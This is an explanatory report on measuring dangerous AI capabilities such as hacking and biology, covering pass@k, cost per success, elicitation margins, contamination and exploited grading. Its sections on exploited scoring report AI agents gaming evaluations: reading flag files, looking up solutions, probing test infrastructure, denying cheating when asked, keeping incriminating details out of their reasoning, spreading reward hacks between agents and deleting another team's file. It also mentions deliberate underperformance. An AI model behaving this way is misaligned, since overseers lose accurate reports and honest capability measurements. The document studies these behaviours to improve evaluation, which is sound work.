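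Evaluators can estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs by finding the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With two passes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain neither pass, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate straight into the formula gives only 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. If no run passes, both methods give zero for every k, so evaluators still need the rule of three.

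pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Attackers usually know whether they have got into a network. But a person with fifty suggested methods for making a pathogen, who can't tell which of them works, would have to test them in a laboratory, so pass@50 would overstate the help they had received. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the value of such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Letting models submit repeatedly added 25.2 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't, even though any correct submission counted in both cases.

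### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators also report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. One model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. It solved a network challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The network challenge looks easier by success rate, but each success costs over four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both as practically solved, since many attackers can afford these sums.

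The cost per success depends on when the evaluator stops each run. Successful runs of the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue to a limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker who abandoned hopeless runs earlier might pay much less than $965. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reports that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises as failing runs use the extra tokens. It recommends calculating the cost at several budgets to find the minimum.

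When every attempt fails, evaluators can't calculate the cost per success directly. Irregular regards a task with no successes as a likely capability boundary, but wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because $10,000 of failures is stronger evidence than $2 of failures. By the rule of three, if n independent attempts at c dollars each all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably above nc/3, a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 on many failed runs can say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $3,300 in that set-up, but a cost of that size might not deter a criminal group expecting a large ransom.

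Irregular admits that its measure has limits. A skilled attacker may have better software and pay less, an unskilled one may pay more, and prices fall over time. Live defences can also raise the cost. When detection would have serious consequences, as in a state's operation against one well-guarded target, the chance of success matters more than the price.

### Average and best performance

Cost per success still applies only to an attacker who repeats the evaluator's set-up. A determined attacker could change the software, increase the budget, or help the model when it gets stuck. An average over many tasks, each run on a small budget without help, is therefore a poor guide to the most a model can do.

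Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that governments need to know the upper limit of what AI can do because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions may soon become common. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after five human interventions. Four were needed because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the other because the agent couldn't find login details the researchers had already provided. An automated benchmark might have counted any of these obstacles as a failure. The run cost about $1,000, too much to repeat hundreds of times, and the researchers accept that one success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend also reporting pass@k for a large k, or success per dollar.

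The average success rate can even rank models in the wrong order when an attacker can retry. Suppose model A passes each of two exercises 30% of the time, while model B passes one 90% of the time and never passes the other. Model B has the higher average, 45% against 30%. But after twenty attempts at each exercise, model A has almost certainly passed both, and model B can have passed only one. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two small mathematics models by rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy rose, but the share of questions the models could solve at least once in many attempts did not.

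Whether a model has "ample resources" also depends on how they are used. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens between ten separate attempts instead of using them all in one long attempt, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the tokens may miss the one that gives a higher score.

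### How far better elicitation moves a score

Recent measurements of how much a model's setup affects its score differ too widely for a single correction to suit every test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of supporting software on a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. Changing only the software moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the software with which Opus did worst on those questions also had a different set of tools. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a programming benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

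A model that fails a test at release may pass it a year later, with no change to its weights, if a newer model has written better supporting software for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote such software for weaker ones, which brought the weaker models closer to the performance of much stronger ones.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than evaluators commonly allow. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, or in the benchmark's own points for HealthBench.

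| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

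The two software benchmarks already had generous token budgets, which probably explains part of their small gains. HealthBench didn't, and its scores still barely moved. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This makes cyber tests especially likely to underestimate capability. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's tests, no model finished a 32-step simulated attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

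Even an attacker with little money could afford several runs with such budgets, since AISI's average run at a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation techniques as a whole can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. These techniques include prompts that ask a model to break a task into parts.

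### Fine-tuning a model that scores zero

Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the intrusion with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and an evaluator who ran it 128 times would probably see no successes. If further training raised the success rate on each step to 70%, the model would complete the intrusion 17% of the time.

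Wang and colleagues tested this idea with artificial algebra problems. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on the chains closely followed the product of the single-step success rates, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training on single steps can therefore raise a model's success rate on the full task from zero to a substantial level. Evaluators can look for this danger by testing the steps separately, because a zero on the full task is much more worrying if the model succeeds at each step some of the time than if it always fails at one of them.

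Kim and colleagues found that further training raised their smaller model's success rate by only half a percentage point on the training questions it had never solved in 256 attempts. The training method compares several attempts at a question and reinforces the correct ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. A model that instead learned from a much stronger model's answers, and probably gained new knowledge from them, solved more questions. A zero score is therefore more likely to remain after fine-tuning if attackers can train the model only on its own failed attempts than if they have good worked examples. However, both studies used small models, and neither involved hacking or biology.

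### Safety margins

Evaluators can never fully elicit a model's capabilities, so they leave a margin between the score they measured and the score that would worry them. The invented company could start by accounting for statistical uncertainty, comparing the top of its 95% interval with the threshold instead of its average. The model would not have passed as safe under that rule.

It would also need a margin for better elicitation. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Going from the company's two million tokens to 50 million is about 4.6 doublings, so a gain of 1.5 points per doubling would raise the model's score from 13% to the threshold. AISI's example is a model that might go from 5% to 30% over the same range, which is more than five points per doubling. The company could measure this gain for its own model by running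 some of the exercises at several budgets.

A margin copied from an older model may be too small. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest, Opus, gained the most from better supporting software on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on it. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. Irregular suggests setting the margin in money instead of percentage points, so that evaluators assume attackers can get the same result for less than the evaluators spent.

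The size of the margin should also depend on the attacker. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent people with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. The company's ordinary programmer could easily afford a $10 run, so the test itself should include one, but expert fine-tuning is probably out of reach. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, it would have to allow for experts too. A model may also underperform deliberately, and a margin based on honest attempts would not cover that.

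Evaluators can justify a smaller margin when more effort stops improving a model's results. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the 32-step attack well before the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. That is much better evidence of inability than a low score from a run that was cut short. But the result applies only to the software AISI used, and the model might have kept improving with different tools.

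## Success from memorised answers and shortcuts

The invented company's model passed four of the forty exercises in all ten attempts, so luck can't explain those passes. Skill might explain them, but the company may have adapted an exercise from a public hacking competition, and the model may have read a solution during training. The flaw may be in a file whose name reveals it, or the flag may be in a folder that the model can open without attacking anything. The grader records a pass in each of these cases, and someone who only counts passes will mistake it for a real intrusion.

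Harding and Sharadin require that success not be a coincidence. This rules out success from recall, giveaway cues or fooling the grader as evidence of a general ability, but an evaluator has to look for each in a different way. They can detect recall by using new tasks. To detect reliance on a cue, they have to use tasks where the cue doesn't accompany the right answer, and to detect a fooled grader, they have to check how the model passed.

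### Recalled answers

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without any dishonesty by the developer. Kapoor and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data as paraphrases, which a search for exact copies would miss. They also point out that any task precise enough to grade automatically is precise enough to train on, and that some platforms, such as Harbor, host both tests and training.

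The most direct way to check for memorised answers is to write a new test of equal difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI, and the researchers matched them to the old ones on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation was one cause.

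The gap between a model's scores on old and new tests understates how much it has memorised. Suppose it has memorised a share m of the old tasks and can solve a share s of any set of tasks by skill. It then scores m + (1 − m)s on the old test and s on a matched new one. If those scores are 80% and 60%, m is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the model has memorised half the old tasks. The gap is only 20 points because the model could have solved 60% of the memorised tasks by skill.

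Altering old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. For their 2024 study *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the best models' scores barely changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

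In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was addition in base nine, where 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine. Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the new rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones, so they seemed to have some general skill but also to rely partly on habit. However, people also find base nine harder, which weakens this interpretation. A lower score under new rules is good evidence of recall only if the new task is no harder for someone who understands it.

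#### Why OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem with harder tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. The benchmark had some bearing on safety decisions because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), autonomous software engineering was a key part of one risk level in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty grading as the reasons for abandoning it.

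To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task, the reference solution and the hidden tests, and could spend 15 turns trying different prompts. One judge model rated how much detail the models revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the reference solution or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's ID number, and reproduced even the line numbers of the change.

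This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many of their passes depended on them. Tasks that skill alone should rarely solve provided better evidence. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). For example, some hidden tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. A skilled programmer cannot work out that name, but a model that has read the original solution may remember it.

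GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the task description didn't require but the project's release notes described. The best published score had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorised answers could plausibly account for a rise of that size, though they may not have caused this one.

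OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer tasks are broken too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Models may have passed those tasks by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch, guessing unstated requirements correctly, or recalling memorised solutions.

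### A perfect score on ExploitBench

OpenAI recently encountered the same problem with ExploitBench, a test of dangerous capability. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI doubted the result and built a new test to check it.

ExploitBench covers 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the vulnerable code for each flaw, a short description, the patch that fixed it and some debugging tools, but no example of an attack. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score for a flaw is the share of these signs the model shows across five attempts, and one attempt that runs arbitrary code earns full marks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

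OpenAI suspected that Astra's exposure to old flaws had inflated this result. In one task, the model received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code. The scoring rule counts this as complete success on the 2023 flaw.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a second set because of these concerns. This set uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, all after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the results for both sets.

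| | ExploitBench | Fresh set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, already public for some time | 20, disclosed June to August 2026 |
| Scoring | Partial credit, pooled over five attempts | Rate of arbitrary code execution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

The 100% and 39% scores measure different things, so the 61-point drop between them is not a measure of memorisation alone. The fresh set gives no partial credit. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution, in which case no model could score 100%.

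Pooling the attempts could alone explain much of the gap. If the 39% is an average over attempts and Astra has the same chance on every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61^5). If it always succeeds on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, five attempts would still give 39%. Without results for each flaw, we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

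GPT-5.6 Sol's results also suggest that memory is an incomplete explanation. Its score dropped by 67 points, slightly more than Astra's, even using the higher of its two results on the fresh set. Both models may have remembered old flaws, but a harder test with stricter scoring would have lowered both scores anyway. To find out how much of Astra's 100% came from memory, OpenAI would have to score both sets by the same rule and match them for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic.

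The fresh set gave better evidence that Astra's skill was real. Astra wrote working exploits for flaws it couldn't have read about in training, and it succeeded more than three times as often as Sol at Sol's better setting. Astra had surely seen similar flaws and standard techniques, but human exploit writers also apply such knowledge to new flaws. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

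The 39% is imprecise, though, because the set has only 20 flaws. If results vary between flaws as much as they possibly could, a rough 95% interval runs from 18% to 60%. Each task also told the model which flaw to exploit, so the set didn't measure how often Astra can find flaws by itself, although the two discoveries show that it sometimes can. Later models may train on discussions of these 20 flaws, so OpenAI will need new ones to test those models fairly.

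### Cues that happen to go with the answer

A model can pass a task it has never seen by using some feature that usually accompanies the right answer. The classic demonstration is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen, which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, then a leading language model, was right 84% of the time on the standard test.

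McCoy and colleagues suspected that such models simply answered yes whenever the second sentence contained only words from the first. In the training data, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and only 261 contradicted it. So they wrote 30,000 new examples, half of which the rule, or one of two similar rules, would get wrong. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". On that half, BERT and three other models were right less than 10% of the time in most categories, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

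Mirzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They added irrelevant details to word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, as if they had to use every number in the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for o1-preview, a reasoning model.

Cues can get into dangerous-capability tests by accident. In one biology test, OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test wasn't meant to reveal that exactly one would, but some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test software. With that information, a model can be right 20% of the time by picking one protein at random, and OpenAI's warning threshold for this test was 30%. The released version of Astra scored zero, so the leak didn't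 raise its score, but the leak was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring the test.

OpenAI found the variable name by reading transcripts. Evaluators can also look for shortcuts by removing the part of a task that a model should need. In a 2018 study, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence in problems like those McCoy later used. A simple program still chose the correct one of three answers for about 67% of the problems in one dataset. An evaluator could do the same with a multiple-choice biology test by showing the model only the answer options. A score well above chance would mean that the options contain clues to the correct answers.

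When software grades a test, a model may score well by exploiting the grader's errors. OpenAI retired a second biology test, in which models designed DNA sequences and another AI model predicted how well the sequences would work. A higher score could mean that a new model was better at biology or that it had learned to reproduce the predictor's mistakes. OpenAI now prefers tests based on laboratory measurements, partly because a design that exploits a predictor's error will not work in a test tube.

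### Exploited scoring

An agent with a command line can fool a grader in more direct ways, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with three versions of the instructions and an audit of each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The models had searched the internet for published solutions, opened the files that held the flags, or looked for clues in the test software. Without the cheated passes, the success rate was 26.1%. For some models, counting cheated passes made the success rate up to five times too high.

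Earlier audits found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a different cyber benchmark, and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The difference might come from newer models, different tasks or more careful auditing.

Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Evaluators therefore can't rely on instructions, and need to close the loopholes and audit the runs.

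The evaluator also can't rely on asking the model afterwards whether it cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models that AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked.

In July 2026, agents tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits, tried to get the answers instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run. To pass, the model must run code on the target and retrieve a flag that didn't exist before the run, and a judge model must confirm that it used the intended flaw. Under these rules, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

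Judges that read transcripts can miss cheating. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details in its written reasoning, so an auditor should also check the commands the model ran and the files it opened. Tasks that nobody can solve honestly are also useful, because any pass must have another explanation.

Counting cheated runs as failures, as the 26.1% figure does, assumes that they would all have failed without cheating, but some would have succeeded. If every run that passed by cheating would also have passed honestly, the rate would be 41.5%, so the results alone leave about 15 points of uncertainty in the honest success rate. Closing the loophole and repeating those runs would reduce that uncertainty.

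Groups of agents may cheat more than single ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. That rose to 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. An evaluator who tests a team of agents should therefore delete a rejected cheat from the team's shared record, as well as refusing to count it.

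#### How much models differ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates in the table are averages over 25 scenarios. Some come from the tracker itself, and those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

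| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates describe propensity, and Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than faking a pass. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Subtracting these percentages from a capability score would therefore not correct it.

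Cheating makes uncorrected scores a poor way to compare models. If one model passes 50% of its hacking runs but cheats in 40% of those passes, its success rate without cheating is 30%. A second model that passes 40% of its runs and cheats in 5% of those passes has a rate of 38%, despite its lower uncorrected score.

The rates also help estimate how much auditing a test needs. If they carried over to the invented company's 400 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about three of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 250. Even three cheating runs could matter if they were the only passes on the hardest exercise. A model that never cheats can still have a contaminated score, because it can recall an answer from training without breaking any rule.

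### When a memorised exploit still works

A memorised exploit is still dangerous to a hospital that runs unpatched software, so recall isn't always a reason to discount a success. When Astra gave up on one V8 flaw and used another that it remembered, it failed the intended exercise but still broke into the program. ExploitGym's judge would reject an attack like that, even though it would be useful to a real attacker.

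This defence of memorised success works for harms that need only known methods. For a criminal who attacks old systems with published flaws, looking up a solution online, which Dreadnode counted as cheating, is as useful as recalling one. An evaluator concerned with such attacks should count both recalled and looked-up exploits as successes if they also work on real systems.

A success shouldn't count if it depends on a shortcut that exists only in the test, such as a protein labelled with the right answer or a flag left in an open folder. But cheating can reveal a different danger. A model that breaks into the test's own infrastructure to steal a flag has failed the exercise, but it has also attacked a real computer system, so the evaluator should record the run as evidence of hacking skill instead of discarding it.

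OpenAI's biology thresholds also distinguish between known and new threats. Its High threshold covers helping novices to create known threats, while its Critical threshold includes helping experts to develop new ones. For known threats, remembering a published laboratory procedure helps make a model useful to an attacker. But OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a model that has memorised the procedure might not be able to help with that.

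Two of OpenAI's tests offer a rough check on whether Astra relied on memorised procedures. On questions about errors in well-known published procedures, Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% that marks the top fifth of experts. On questions about procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online, it scored 48.4%, well above the corresponding mark of 36.4%. If Astra had relied mainly on memory, it should have compared better with experts on the published procedures. The two tests differ in other ways, and Astra refused some questions in both, so this is only weak evidence that its troubleshooting skill is real.

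Recalled answers are very weak evidence about harms that need new methods. Chrome's developers fix flaws once they know about them, so an exploit from 2024 doesn't work against an up-to-date browser. Flaws that have just become public fall between these cases, because attackers can exploit them until users install the patch. Success there depends on writing a new exploit quickly, which is the skill OpenAI's fresh set measured.

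Measuring a model's ability to find unknown flaws requires a different test. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, all but one of the flaws in the 22 challenges were previously unknown, so the models had almost no known answers to remember. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one. OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas of their own. It found several unknown flaws and broke into a version without some of the usual protections after 29 hours, then into the official release after another 12. These results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical for cyber risk more than its perfect score on ExploitBench does, because that level is defined by unknown flaws and new attack strategies.

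Some tests mix tasks that require finding a new flaw with tasks that can be solved using a known one. Irregular says this is true of its FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. A defender would learn much more from separate totals for known and new flaws, because prompt patching protects against only the known ones.

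The distinction matters most for models weaker than Astra. Someone who saw only Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench might think it a serious threat to any browser, while someone who saw only its one success in 22 on Sandbox Bench might think it harmless. The ExploitBench result is more relevant to an organisation that is years behind on its updates, even if Sol owed much of that result to memory.

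## Whether success carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Suppose an audit shows that none of the passes by the invented company's model relied on remembered answers or shortcuts. The company still has to decide what those passes predict about the model's performance on hospital networks, which differ from the practice systems. A success rate is an average over one mix of tasks, so it can be a poor guide to a different mix if the model is much better at some kinds of task than at others.

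For example, suppose half the exercises require a model to find a flaw in a program and half require it to move from one machine to another. A model that solves all of one kind and none of the other scores 50%, as does a model that solves half of each kind, but their scores will differ if the mix changes.

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 80% | 50% |
| Moving between machines | 20% | 50% |
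| The test (half of each) | 50% | 50% |
| New set, 90% flaw-finding | 74% | 50% |
| New set, 10% flaw-finding | 26% | 50% |
| Attack that needs one success of each kind | 16% | 25% |

The last row multiplies the two rates, which assumes that the steps are independent. A reader could work out the rows below the average from the separate rates, but not from the average alone.

### Rankings that change with the tasks

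*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real models. Its Embodied Agent Arena tests ten vision-language models (VLMs, which process images as well as text) on 1,000 problems, from judging distances in a picture to controlling a simulated robot arm.

Which model did better on the 182 robot-handling tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of them and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 44.0%. But the tasks came from thirteen collections of very different sizes, and if each collection counts equally, Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5%. Opus's lead in the overall count comes from one large collection, RoboTwin, where it completed 23 of the 50 tasks and Gemini completed 14. On the other 132 tasks, Gemini completed 66 and Opus 64. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck could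 easily explain gaps this small.

Some leads depend less on which tasks are included. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, which involve household, navigation and science procedures, compared with 70.1% for Gemini and 63.7% for Claude Fable. When Huang and colleagues removed two collections that rely on text or symbols, Astra still led with 66.7% and Gemini had 60.3%, but Fable's score fell to 33.3%.

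Scores on written questions were also a poor guide to performance on planning tasks. Alibaba's Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on questions about spatial relations, 68.9% to 69.4%, but completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks. Each spatial question requires one judgement about a supplied image or video, whereas most planning tasks require the model to choose actions, notice their effects and check that it has reached the goal. A written test of biology or hacking knowledge could mislead evaluators about practical skill in the same way.

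Chollet's ARC puzzles test transfer more directly, because each puzzle has its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model at medium effort solved 53% of the first version's puzzles but under 3% of the second version's. Later models did much better on the second version, so these figures don't reflect current ability, but they show that a score on one set of new puzzles can be a poor predictor of the score on a harder set. The third version replaces the puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player must discover.

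### Predicting success from ability and difficulty

Evaluators can make better predictions if they know how hard each task is. In the simplest version of item response theory, the probability that a model passes depends on its ability θ minus the task's difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher, and a 12% chance when it is two units lower.

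Suppose the company's model has an ability of 1. It should pass an exercise of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time, but break into a hospital network of difficulty 4 only about 5% of the time. The second prediction requires knowing the hospital network's difficulty. The usual method estimates difficulty from the passes and failures of many test-takers, so it can't give a value for a task that nobody has attempted. A single ability score also can't distinguish a specialist from an all-rounder.

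In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimate difficulty from the task itself. They wrote 18 scales to measure what a question demands. The scales cover five areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model uses written descriptions and examples to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. A puzzle about what another person falsely believes might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

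Zhou and colleagues then gave 15 models 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate each ability, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a wrong answer on a logic question, for example, was less likely to result from missing knowledge. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. In their simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

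#### How well the predictions hold up

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict from the demand ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared these programs with a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the probability that each method assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. The scores are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

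| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based only on a model's average score get exactly 0.5 on this measure, because they give every question the same chance of success. Predictions based on the demand ratings did much better, even on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their probabilities were also close to the real success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

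The predictions worsened most for the strongest model, o1, whose figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The figure for the weaker GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where o1 starts to fail. Dangerous-capability tests could easily have the same problem, since the tasks that matter most are often harder than anything in the test.

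A later summary, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the results of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o got 71% of the original questions right, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time for that model, which makes the 88% less impressive than it sounds. In the summary's example of why demand levels matter, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, with no change in its ability, because the second benchmark demands more.

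These results come from written questions, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent attacking a network. Evaluators would need new scales for demands such as avoiding detection, and enough test tasks at each level to see where a model starts to fail.

#### Whether one strength can make up for a weakness

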